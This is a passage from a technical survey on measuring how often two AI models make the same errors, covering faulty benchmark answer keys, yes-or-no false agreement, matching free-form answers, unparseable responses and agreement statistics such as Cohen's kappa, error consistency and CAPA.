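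The effect is smaller when the systems' genuine errors fall on the same items. If the errors of the two 95% systems had a correlation of 0.375 and their wrong answers still matched only by chance, the overlap with the faulty key would be about 0.64, still nearly twice the true figure. A permutation test would not reveal the problem, because the matches do line up item by item.

Epstein found a faulty key of this kind in *AusClinBench*. The key for a question about preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever was based on a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while eight gave the outdated rule and were marked right. This one question therefore added an identical wrong answer to each of the 171 pairs among those 19 models.

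### Chen's audit of MATH-500

A similar problem led to the retraction of a result about shared failures. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with free-form answers. Every model appeared to fail on the same 17 questions, or 5.2% of those tested. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Chen took the excess as a sign of a factor common to all the models, which would also limit the benefit of voting among them.

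Chen's later web page, *When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win* (2026), reports an audit of all 17 questions. Sixteen had grading defects, such as a reference answer of "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other involved a truncated answer. The corrected count is 0 of 330, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 1%.

Chen counted joint failures rather than identical answers, but the same defects would inflate overlap. If every model answers 5 and the grader accepts only "x=5", every pair of models is marked as giving the same wrong answer. Before the first release, Chen had found that the program for extracting answers misjudged Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Fixing that fault did not reveal the others. Chen concludes that the correlations can show that models fail together, but finding out why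 requires reading the questions.

Other apparent shared failures also disappeared. Chen had removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and reported that every model failed on ten of them, but most of those ten made no sense without their options. On 54 questions that did make sense without them, at least one model answered each question correctly. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, the only question that every model still failed was one of 124 from MMLU-Pro, which reviewers judged ambiguous.

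Strict grading can also lower overlap. Epstein's scoring program rejected "the entire limb" because the key had "entire_limb". If two models give the correct answer in different words, such a program can mark both wrong and treat their answers as different, which adds a joint error without a match. After Epstein gave nine questions of this kind a fixed list of options, cases in which a model failed one of them both with and without the relevant rule fell from 107 to 16. Part of the fall may have occurred because recognising the right answer in a list is easier than producing it.

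### How common faulty items are

Joint errors contain a larger share of faulty items than the whole test, because a system that answers correctly is marked wrong on nearly every item with a wrong key. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark that people have relabelled twice. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share is 28% among the images that one standard network gets wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group get wrong.

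Guo expresses the effect with a simple formula:

share of faulty items among joint errors = share of faulty items in the test × (share of faulty items that every system fails ÷ share of all items that every system fails)

In the worked example, the share of joint errors that come from the key is 0.02 × (0.967 ÷ 0.0218), or about 0.89. More accurate systems fail on fewer sound items, which lowers the divisor and raises this share.

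The same thing happens when a question is incomplete. In *FinExam-10K*, 25% of the finance questions lack a table, case description or other material needed to answer them. All 17 models failed on the same 188 questions, 75% of which were incomplete. An incomplete question may lead the models to different answers or to the same guess, so its effect on overlap is harder to predict than that of a wrong key.

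Several recent audits have found error rates well above the 2% of the worked example:

- **FrontierMath.** Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in this advanced mathematics benchmark.
- **SWE-Bench Pro.** OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in this programming benchmark are broken.
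- **Humanity's Last Exam.** The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of Humanity's Last Exam, confirmed 668 of the exam's 2,500 expert-level questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Where the original question or answer was wrong, the revision raised the accuracy of eight models by 30 to 40 percentage points on average, so many of their earlier "errors" must have come from the test. The reviewers used models' answers as supporting evidence, which could have tilted some revisions towards what models tend to say, but experts made the final decisions.

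Some of these percentages include faults other than wrong keys. A programming task may have unsuitable tests, and a mathematics problem may need only a clearer statement. The benchmarks are also unusually difficult, and older or easier ones may have fewer faults. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) analysed 20,986 items from seven benchmarks of mixed difficulty. Its method flagged 874 items, or about 4%, and roughly four in five of those had a wrong label or no single best answer. Even that rate is high enough to account for most of the joint errors of two accurate systems.

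Land and Bikel found errors from the mathematics set GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks that had reused their questions. High overlap on two benchmarks that share questions may therefore come from the same faulty items, so it should not count as two independent findings.

### Checking the joint errors by hand

The most direct remedy is to read the items behind the matching errors. This matters most for accurate systems, and it also takes the least work for them because they have few joint errors. In the worked example, the researcher would need to check only about 19 identical errors to find that 18 came from the key.

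With so few joint errors, it is better to check all of them, not only the identical ones, and score both systems again with the corrected key. The two systems give different answers on about 1.3 of the faulty items because one system made a real mistake. If the researcher removes only the faulty items with identical answers, the overlap falls to about 0.22, below the true figure of 0.33.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading problems. In GSM8K, for instance, it found keys that treated percentage growth or depreciation as linear when the process is exponential. Two models that both did the calculation correctly would give the same answer and both be marked wrong.

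Models can help find suspicious items, but they shouldn't be the final check on whether the key is wrong. Land and Bikel flag items on which stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to agree with the key. GPT-5.4, combining the assessments of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 items that scored highest on this measure to be mislabelled. If strong models share a misconception, this procedure could classify a correct key as wrong and remove the shared errors that a study of overlap is meant to measure.

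Human reviewers who don't know which items are suspect provide a better check. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) used such a review for a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The reviewers found defects in 40 (55%) of 73 reference queries that an AI-assisted check had flagged. They also found defects in three (7.5%) of 40 questions on which the benchmark's tests had never rejected a model's answer. Across all the reviewed items, the human verdict matched the AI flag 71% of the time, whereas two experts agreed with each other 94% of the time.

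### Comparing many pairs

With a corrected key, a researcher can compare several pairs on a common set of items, such as those that every system in the study got wrong. Differences in overlap then can't come from the pairs having failed different items. Correcting the key first matters because Guo found that items failed by every system are especially likely to be faulty. The common set also shrinks with each added system and may contain mostly traps, so its overlap describes only items that are hard for all the systems.

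Tieman and Markou compare each pair of models on the items both got wrong. When they test whether similar models share more wrong answers, they control for the pair's average accuracy and the difference between the two models' accuracies. This removes differences associated with accuracy, but pairs with the same accuracy may still fail on different kinds of items.

Another problem with large comparisons is that the pairs share models. Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 703 pairs, and each model belongs to 37 of them. A model that answers unusually affects all 37 of its pairs, so an analysis that treats the 703 pairs as independent observations will overstate the certainty of its results.

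Tieman and Markou therefore use a bootstrap that resamples models instead of pairs, so leaving out a model also leaves out all its pairs. A bootstrap draws a new sample from the data with replacement, so some members appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the result. They repeat this 2,000 times and use the spread of the results to get a confidence interval.

Resampling models shows how much a result depends on which models the researcher included. The questions need resampling too, to show how much the result depends on them. Epstein resamples both when pooling results across models. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's tendency to repeat an answer on AIME had a correlation of 0.31 with whether its most common answer was right. Resampling only the questions gave an interval of 0.21 to 0.41. Resampling the people who had run the model, and then the questions each had used,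 widened it to 0.13 to 0.45.

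## Yes-or-no decisions, numbers and free-form answers

Overlap works best on questions with a few fixed options, where it is obvious whether two wrong answers match. It is uninformative on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match. When systems answer in their own words or with numbers, the researcher first has to decide what counts as the same answer.

### When there is only one way to be wrong

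A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so overlap and its chance level are both 1 for every pair of systems. Rescaling doesn't help, because the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. For this reason, Billa leaves out overlap on SST-2, where systems label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

On yes-or-no questions, the rate of joint errors can still vary, but it is weaker evidence of a common cause, because two systems may fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. The invented pairs X and Y failed together equally often and differed only in which distractors they chose. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so that difference cannot appear.

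Suppose half the claims in a test are easy and half are hard. Two systems each misjudge 2% of the easy claims and 38% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each half. Each system is wrong on 20% of the claims overall, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to be wrong on 4%. They are actually both wrong on 7.2%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.20. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, raises the same problem for programs that grade mathematics answers.

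### How often two systems accept the same false claim

For yes-or-no judgements, Gorbett and colleagues measure false agreement, the share of false claims that both systems accept as true. The earlier formula for joint errors also gives this rate if p_A and p_B are the shares of false claims that A and B accept. The first term, p_A p_B, is the rate expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the part due to their correlation ρ.

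In the earlier example with error rates of 10% and 5%, the second term is ρ × 6.5%. False agreement rises from 0.5% with independent errors to 2.3% at a correlation of 0.28, and reaches its maximum of 5% at about 0.69. The correlation can't go higher, because A makes errors that B doesn't.

These figures also show how useful A is as a check on B, the more accurate system. A exposes one of B's errors whenever it rejects a false claim that B accepts. It exposes 90% of B's errors if the two systems' errors are independent, 53% at a correlation of 0.28, and none at the maximum correlation.

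### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a lower bound that doesn't require an answer key:

1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. One of their pairs states that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and that it is larger.
2. Ask each system about the two claims separately.
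3. Count the pairs on which both systems accept both claims.
4. Divide by the total number of pairs.

The two claims in each pair contradict each other and exactly one is false, so a system that accepts both must have accepted a false claim. We can tell this without doing the arithmetic. If both systems accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The rate at which both systems accept the same false claim is therefore at least the share of pairs in which both accept both claims.

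Suppose two systems judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the method gives a lower bound of 6% without an answer key.

In the other four pairs, at least one system accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Suppose both systems do this, accepting that sixty-one is larger and rejecting that it is smaller. Their answers are consistent and agree with each other, as they would if sixty-one really were larger. More unlabelled answers can't show whether the systems are right unless we assume something about which claims are true.

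Without an answer key, the only available upper bound on false agreement is the share of pairs on which both systems accept at least one of the same claims. This bound is too loose to be of much use in practice. For the models' own yes-or-no answers, its median was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

The lower bound also depends on well-formed pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two systems that correctly accept both will appear to share an error, much as they would with a faulty answer key.

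### Results for 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They turned five datasets into true and false claims, covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one statement to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. They measured each model's judgement by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and separately with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations.

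The models' own answers had a false agreement rate of 30.2%, partly because the models said yes too readily. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that answers and probes accepted the same share of claims, the rate was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. Most of this difference came from the probes' higher accuracy. The part of the rate expected from independent errors was 9.3% for the answers and 5.4% for the probes, while the part due to correlation was 4.0% and 3.7%.

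The researchers could build opposite claims for four of the datasets. With the adjusted thresholds, the label-free method detected 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers and 5% to 77% of it in the probes' answers. The 5% figure came from mass-mean probes on the passage questions, where both probes gave consistent wrong answers in 73% of the shared errors.

Training probably contributed to this, because the researchers trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent answers. When they trained the same type of probe on only one claim of each pair, the share detected on the passage questions rose from 5% to 20%. A low count from this method can therefore mean either that two systems share few errors or that they make their shared errors consistently.

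Pairing models from different families lowered their error correlation but made little difference to false agreement. With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, while false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic-regression probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The rise came from two families that had only one model each. These models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. With mass-mean probes, the drop of about one percentage point remained, but it was not statistically significant among models of similar size.

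Lower correlation helps so little because it reduces only the second term of the formula, which accounts for about half of false agreement. Because rates for individual pairs on individual datasets ranged from 0.5% to 29%, measuring a particular pair's shared errors is better than inferring them from the models' families.

### Why a match between free-form answers is stronger evidence

A match between two wrong answers is more informative when there are many possible wrong answers. Ding chose GPQA and AIME partly because GPQA questions have few possible wrong answers and AIME questions have many. Under the uniform model, two systems that are both wrong match one time in three on GPQA, which has four options per question, and one time in 999 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

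If a common cause would make a match certain, observing a match multiplies the odds of that cause over coincidence by 1 divided by the chance level. This factor is 3 for a four-option question and 999 for AIME. The AIME figure is usually much too high, because a problem may have a tempting wrong answer. If independent systems would match 20% of the time on a particular problem, the factor is only 5.

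Results from *LLMs as a Jury* fit this pattern. The most common answer among its four models was right on 43% of AIME 2025 problems and 46% of questions from the ten-option MMLU-Pro, so the two tests were about equally hard for the panel. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, but on none of the 30 AIME problems. If the rate on AIME were also 14.3%, the chance of seeing no such cases in 30 problems would be only about 1%. The tests also cover different subjects, so the number of possible answers may not fully explain the difference.

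The value of a shared wrong number can suggest why the systems made the same mistake. On a GPQA question about a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, all four models calculated 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key had 3,536. The numbers differ by a factor of √2, which suggests that the models shared an assumption about the acceleration.

### Deciding when two answers are the same

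Free-form answers require three comparisons per item: A's answer with the key, B's answer with the key, and the two answers with each other. The rule for matching answers affects all three. The invented example below applies three rules to the same five items.

| Answer key | A | B | Exact text | Numeric value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Same error | Same error | Same error |
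| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1/4 | Different errors | Same error | Same error |
| 7 | 12 | 15 | Different errors | Different errors | Different errors |
| Ottawa | Toronto | The city of Toronto | Different errors | Can't compare | Same error |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Same error | Both right | Both right |
| Overlap | | | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

Exact matching misses two real matches and creates a false one in the last row, where both systems are right. Numeric matching fixes the last row but can't handle the question about Ottawa.

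*LLMs as a Jury* contains real cases like the one in the last row. Its panel gave six unanimous answers on GPQA that were marked wrong, but two of them were correct. In one case, the models wrote "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". Removing the two cases lowers the rate of unanimous errors from 3% to 2%.

Grading defects like those in Chen's audit can be common. *General-Reasoner* (2025) examined answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct across many subjects. A rule-based grader accepted only 22.2% of them, while a language model trained to grade answers accepted 78.7%. Gemini may have misjudged some answers, but a gap this large suggests that the rules rejected many correct ones.

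Xin compared several rules with human judgements on 5,556 mathematics answers. Exact matching agreed with the human verdict on 75.9% of them, and ignoring differences in spacing and formatting raised this to 89.5%. Numeric comparison worked on only 31% of the answers, but agreed with the human verdict on 98.2% of those. The sample was chosen partly by whether the rules agreed with one another, so these rates may not hold for mathematics answers in general.

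Grading mistakes also tend to affect several answers to the same question. Xin had a small model answer each question eight times and found a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors on answers to the same question. Some of this correlation may come from differences in difficulty, but the grader can also make the same mistake on answers that share a format.

Rules for matching numeric answers need a tolerance, and the results depend on whether it is absolute or relative. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.000001. Xin allows a difference of 0.01% of the value. Both rules are for comparing answers with a key, but they would also give different results for some pairs of wrong answers. For example, 1,000 and 1,000.05 match only under Xin's rule. Only Madhyastha's rule would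 match 0.0000012 and 0.0000019, even though the second number is more than 50% larger.

Grouping answers by meaning requires deciding how broad the groups should be. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests language models on Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues, and one of its error categories is answers that fit only two. Two models could give different words that both belong to this category. Counting them as a match would measure whether the models make the same kind of mistake, not whether they give the same answer.

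The chance level must use the same answer groups as the overlap, because broader groups raise the overlap even between independent systems. If two independent systems choose among ten equally common wrong answers, they match 10% of the time. If a researcher merges those answers into five groups of two, they match 20%.

Checking every wrong answer by hand is often impractical. The models and people in *The Shared Word* gave 18,866 different wrong answers, so the researchers concentrated on those that recurred. They checked 532 not-yet-reviewed answers that had occurred at least six times and found only three that the key should have accepted. This approach also suits a study of overlap, because an answer that only one system gives can't produce a match.

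Some studies do not compare wrong free-form answers. Madhyastha looks only at which free-form items two models fail on, and only where there is a clear test of right and wrong. Billa leaves TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, out of the error comparison.

### Responses that a program cannot read

Sometimes a scoring program can't find an answer in a model's response. If it labels every such response "unparseable" and marks it wrong, two such responses will look like the same wrong answer.

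Unreadable responses can be common even when a model only has to answer yes or no. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgements, 7.1% of 84,088 responses were unreadable. The rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Suppose two systems fail to give a readable answer at the two highest of those rates on a test with four options. Each is wrong on 20% of its readable responses and chooses distractors at random, and all of these events are independent. On 1,000 items, they will both give readable wrong answers on about 22, with an overlap of 0.33. Both responses will be unreadable on about 63 other items. If every unreadable response counts as an error and two unreadable responses count as a match, the overlap is 0.44. If unreadable responses still count as errors but never match any other response, it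 is 0.05.

How to treat unreadable responses depends on the purpose. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, count them as disagreement, because an unreadable check should not count as support for an answer. Zhang and colleagues exclude them when estimating a model's preferences among wrong answers. Excluding them is also better when measuring overlap, since an unreadable response doesn't show which wrong answer a system would have given.

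Excluding unreadable responses can introduce bias if some kinds of questions are more likely to produce them, so it is worth reporting results with and without those items. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, first scored unreadable responses as errors and then repeated its comparisons without those documents. Mistral 7B gave 2,771 unreadable responses to 38,377 documents, and its accuracy rose by about three percentage points when they were excluded. Because gpt-oss-20b gave only nine, the two models could have at most nine false matches caused by unreadable responses.

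### Correlated errors in numerical judgements

Exact matches are of little use when systems estimate a quantity. Forecasts of 71% and 74% for an event that doesn't happen are nearly the same mistake, but they don't match. Researchers can instead calculate each system's signed error (its estimate minus the true value) and correlate the two systems' errors across items. A positive correlation means that when one system's error is higher than its average, the other's tends to be too.

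Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, applied this to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimated the probability of each event. The signed error was this probability minus the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' signed errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, averaging 0.77.

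Some of the events had happened before the models were trained, so the models might have known the outcomes. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78.

All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation does not capture this shared bias, because it measures only how errors vary around each model's average error. Researchers should report the average signed errors separately.

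Spiro concludes that the models act almost like a single forecaster, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The variance of each forecast is 1/12 and the variance of the outcome is 1/4. The correlation between their errors is then

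(1/4) ÷ (1/12 + 1/4) = 0.75

The models in the study did much better than the random forecasters, with average squared errors between 0.16 and 0.18 compared with 0.33. But the example shows that a correlation near 0.77 is possible without any shared misjudgement. Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions, so they are not a reliable baseline either.

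A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so it can't create a correlation, and the random forecasters' correlation would be zero. Any remaining correlation between the models would come from their forecasts, although both could be responding to the same misleading detail in a question.

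## What agreement statistics add

Overlap describes only the items that both systems get wrong, so researchers usually report it alongside other statistics. Billa, for example, gives three figures for each pair of speech systems: Cohen's kappa for how often their answers agree, overlap for whether they make the same errors, and McNemar's test for whether one is more accurate. Such statistics differ mainly in which of the five outcomes they use. The formulas below use a letter for the number of items with each outcome:

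- **R:** both right
- **a:** only A right
- **b:** only B right
- **s:** both wrong, same answer
- **d:** both wrong, different answers

Overlap is s ÷ (s + d), where s is the number of items on which both systems give the same wrong answer and d is the number on which they give different wrong answers. Two invented pairs of systems, X and Y, are each tested on N = 1,000 items. In each pair, both systems are right on 700 items (R = 700), and each system alone is right on another 100 (a = b = 100). Both systems are wrong on the remaining 100. Pair X has s = 90 and d = 10, so its overlap is 0.90, while pair Y has s = 35 and d = 65, so its overlap is 0.35.

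### Agreement on all the answers

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two systems give the same answer:

raw agreement = (R + s) ÷ N

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two systems give the same answer, is 0.79 for pair X and 0.735 for pair Y. Two systems disagree when only one is right or when they give different wrong answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance. If q_A(j) is the share of all A's answers, right or wrong, that are answer j, and q_B(j) is the same share for B, then

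expected agreement = sum over all answers j of q_A(j) × q_B(j)

kappa = (raw agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If both systems spread their answers evenly over four letters, the expected agreement is 0.25, and kappa is 0.72 for pair X and 0.65 for pair Y.

Both statistics can be computed without an answer key. Their weakness is that they rise with accuracy. Two independent systems that are each 95% accurate on four-option questions have a kappa of 0.87, higher than pair X's.

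Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also object to using Cohen's kappa on multiple-choice tests. Kappa's expected agreement depends on how often each system gives each answer, but option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next, and the order of the options is arbitrary. Kappa makes more sense for fixed labels such as Sport or Business.

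### Agreement on which items are right and wrong

Error consistency applies the kappa formula after reducing every answer to right or wrong. It therefore merges the two kinds of joint error:

observed agreement = (R + s + d) ÷ N

expected agreement = accuracy of A × accuracy of B + (1 − accuracy of A) × (1 − accuracy of B)

The result is 0.375 for both X and Y.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency between two equally accurate systems as the share of results that one copies from the other. In this model, B copies A's result, right or wrong, on that share of items and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If both systems are 80% accurate and B copies 37.5% of results, both are wrong on 7.5% of items through copying and on another 2.5% by coincidence, which gives the 100 joint errors of pairs X and Y.

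Error consistency is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high it can go. Suppose A is 95% accurate, B is 60% accurate, and B misses every item that A misses. They agree on 65% of items, compared with 59% expected by chance, so error consistency is only 0.15. If one system makes no errors, the value is zero regardless of the other's errors. Klein and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting error consistency without the two accuracies.

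They also found that the figure is imprecise. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. When they added intervals to published comparisons of people and image-recognition networks, the general gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks were not statistically significant.

Error Jaccard also ignores which wrong answers the systems gave, but unlike error consistency it leaves out the items both got right. It divides the joint errors by the number of items that at least one system gets wrong:

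error Jaccard = (s + d) ÷ (a + b + s + d)

The name comes from the Jaccard index, a standard measure of how much two sets overlap. Kostikova and colleagues apply it to the sets of statements that two models mislabel. Its value is 100 ÷ 300, or 0.33, for both X and Y.

Error Jaccard has no built-in correction for chance. If the systems have error rates p_A and p_B and their errors are independent, its expected value is

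p_A p_B ÷ (p_A + p_B − p_A p_B)

If two systems make errors independently, their expected error Jaccard is 0.11 when both are 80% accurate, 0.25 at 60% and 0.03 at 95%. An error Jaccard of 0.25 is therefore no more than chance would produce at 60% accuracy, but about ten times the chance level at 95%.

### Whether one system is more accurate

McNemar's test uses only the items on which one system is right and the other wrong. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of 19 models, uses a common version of the formula:

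test statistic = (|a − b| − 1)² ÷ (a + b)

The vertical bars mean that the sign of the difference doesn't matter. If the two systems are equally accurate, a and b should be about the same, so a large statistic is evidence that their accuracies differ. For small samples, an exact version of the test treats each item that only one system got right as a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items. Both methods are right on seven and both wrong on four, while one method alone is right on eight and the other alone on one. Nine tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as eight to one about 4% of the time. The four joint errors don't enter the calculation, so the result is the same whether or not the wrong answers match.

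A non-significant result from McNemar's test doesn't show that two systems behave alike. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares a Mistral model with Llama 3 8B on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. One model alone was right on 121 questions, and the other alone was right on 120. These counts are nearly equal, so the test finds no significant difference in accuracy, even though the models differed in correctness on 241 questions. It finds no difference in pairs X and Y either, because a and b are equal in each.

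### Cohen's kappa on the joint errors alone

Misclassification agreement is the statistic Xu and colleagues proposed to make up for what error consistency ignores. They discard every item that either system gets right and compute Cohen's kappa on the remaining answers, using only s and d:

misclassification agreement = (overlap − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

Misclassification agreement uses the pooled model's chance level, so it is overlap rescaled to allow for the wrong answers each system gives most often. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over four letters, the chance level is 0.25, and misclassification agreement is 0.87 for pair X and 0.13 for pair Y.

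The value for pair Y is misleadingly high because the pooled chance level is too low when the correct letter varies. With k equally common answers, independent random errors match with probability 1/(k − 1), but the pooled chance level is 1/k. The formula therefore gives these errors a misclassification agreement of 1/(k − 1)² instead of zero. This is 0.11 for four answers, which accounts for most of pair Y's 0.13, but less than 0.005 for sixteen. The flaw hardly matters for image classification with many categories, the kind of task for which Xu and colleagues developed the statistic.

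Their second proposal, class-level error similarity, doesn't require the systems to have been tested on the same items. For each true class, it compares the distribution of A's wrong labels with that of B's, including errors only one of them makes. Researchers can therefore apply it to an old system for which only a table of errors by class survives. But it can't distinguish systems that make errors on the same items from systems that merely tend to make the same kinds of error. The two independent systems in the earlier news example, which both mislabelled Sci/Tech stories as Business 90% of the time, would have the maximum class-level similarity.

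### CAPA

CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, combines right and wrong answers in one statistic. Goel and colleagues wanted a measure that corrects for accuracy, as error consistency does, but also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. They also wanted to use the probabilities a language model gives to each option, not only its top choice.

Let P_A(o) be the probability that A gives to option o on a question, and let c_A be the average probability it gives to the correct option over the whole test. Then

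observed agreement = average over questions of [sum over options o of P_A(o) × P_B(o)]

expected agreement = c_A c_B + (1 − c_A)(1 − c_B) × average over questions of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. The first term of the expected agreement covers matches on the correct option, and the second covers matches on a wrong one.

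When only the chosen answers are available, each model's choice gets probability 1 and the other options get 0. Observed agreement is then raw agreement, and c_A and c_B are the accuracies. For pairs X and Y, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is 0.39 for X and 0.24 for Y. On questions with two options, the factor 1/(k − 1) is 1, and this version of CAPA equals error consistency.

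Agreement statistics handle close calls better when they use the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that assign 49% and 51% to two options, but in opposite order. The models have different top choices even though their probabilities are nearly the same. Observed agreement on this question is 0 when calculated from top choices and about 0.50 when calculated from probabilities.

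But the probabilistic version also counts uncertainty as disagreement. Suppose two copies of one model assign a probability of 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of three distractors on every question. Their observed and expected agreement are both 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, so CAPA is zero even though the models are identical. A low value can therefore mean that two models favour different answers or that they are similarly unsure.

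The factor 1/(k − 1) is also based on the assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly over the distractors. Goel and colleagues chose it because option letters have no fixed meaning from one question to the next, so the models' overall letter preferences can't give a better estimate. When some distractors are more tempting than others, the expected agreement is too low and CAPA is too high. Suppose two independent systems match on 60% of their joint errors because of such distractors. Hard-choice CAPA should be zero, but it is 0.03 if both systems are 80% accurate, which is a small error, and 0.13 if both are 40% accurate.

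Tieman and Markou compared CAPA with their own measure, which uses other models' answers to estimate how often models choose each wrong option on a question. On eight benchmarks with fixed options, the two measures ranked pairs of models almost identically after correction for chance, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00. CAPA was higher for the same pairs, as we would expect if it is wrong to assume that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. CAPA therefore seems safe for ranking pairs on one test but less so for judging how far a pair's agreement is above chance.

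For free-form answers, Goel and colleagues recommend using hard choices and setting the chance of matching wrong answers to zero. This is reasonable when wrong answers are scattered, but it counts every match on a tempting wrong number as similarity between the models.

### How overlap and error Jaccard multiply

Tieman and Markou's main measure, before its correction for chance, is the number of identical wrong answers divided by the number of items that at least one system gets wrong. Multiplying and dividing by the number of joint errors, s + d, splits it into two factors:

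s ÷ (a + b + s + d) = [(s + d) ÷ (a + b + s + d)] × [s ÷ (s + d)]

The first factor is what Tieman and Markou call joint failure, which is the same quantity as error Jaccard, and the second is overlap. So

P(same wrong answer | at least one wrong) = error Jaccard × overlap

The equation also holds when each model answers several times, provided that all three quantities use the same pairings of runs.

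The error Jaccard multiplied by the overlap doesn't equal the combined measure after each quantity has been corrected for chance. With uniform guessing among three distractors, pair X has a corrected error Jaccard of 0.25 and a corrected overlap of 0.85, whose product is 0.21, but the corrected combined measure is 0.27. Averages over several tests don't multiply exactly either, so it is best to multiply the raw figures for one pair on one test.

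Two more invented pairs show that systems can make few joint errors but give the same wrong answer in most of them, or the reverse. These systems also have 80% accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions. Pair V has only 40 joint errors, but 36 of them are identical. Pair W has 180 joint errors, of which 66 are identical. The table assumes that all answers, right and wrong, are spread evenly over the four letters.

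| Statistic | Pair X | Pair Y | Pair V | Pair W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint errors | 100 | 100 | 40 | 180 |
| Raw agreement | 0.79 | 0.735 | 0.676 | 0.846 |
| Cohen's kappa on all answers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Error consistency | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Error Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Misclassification agreement | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
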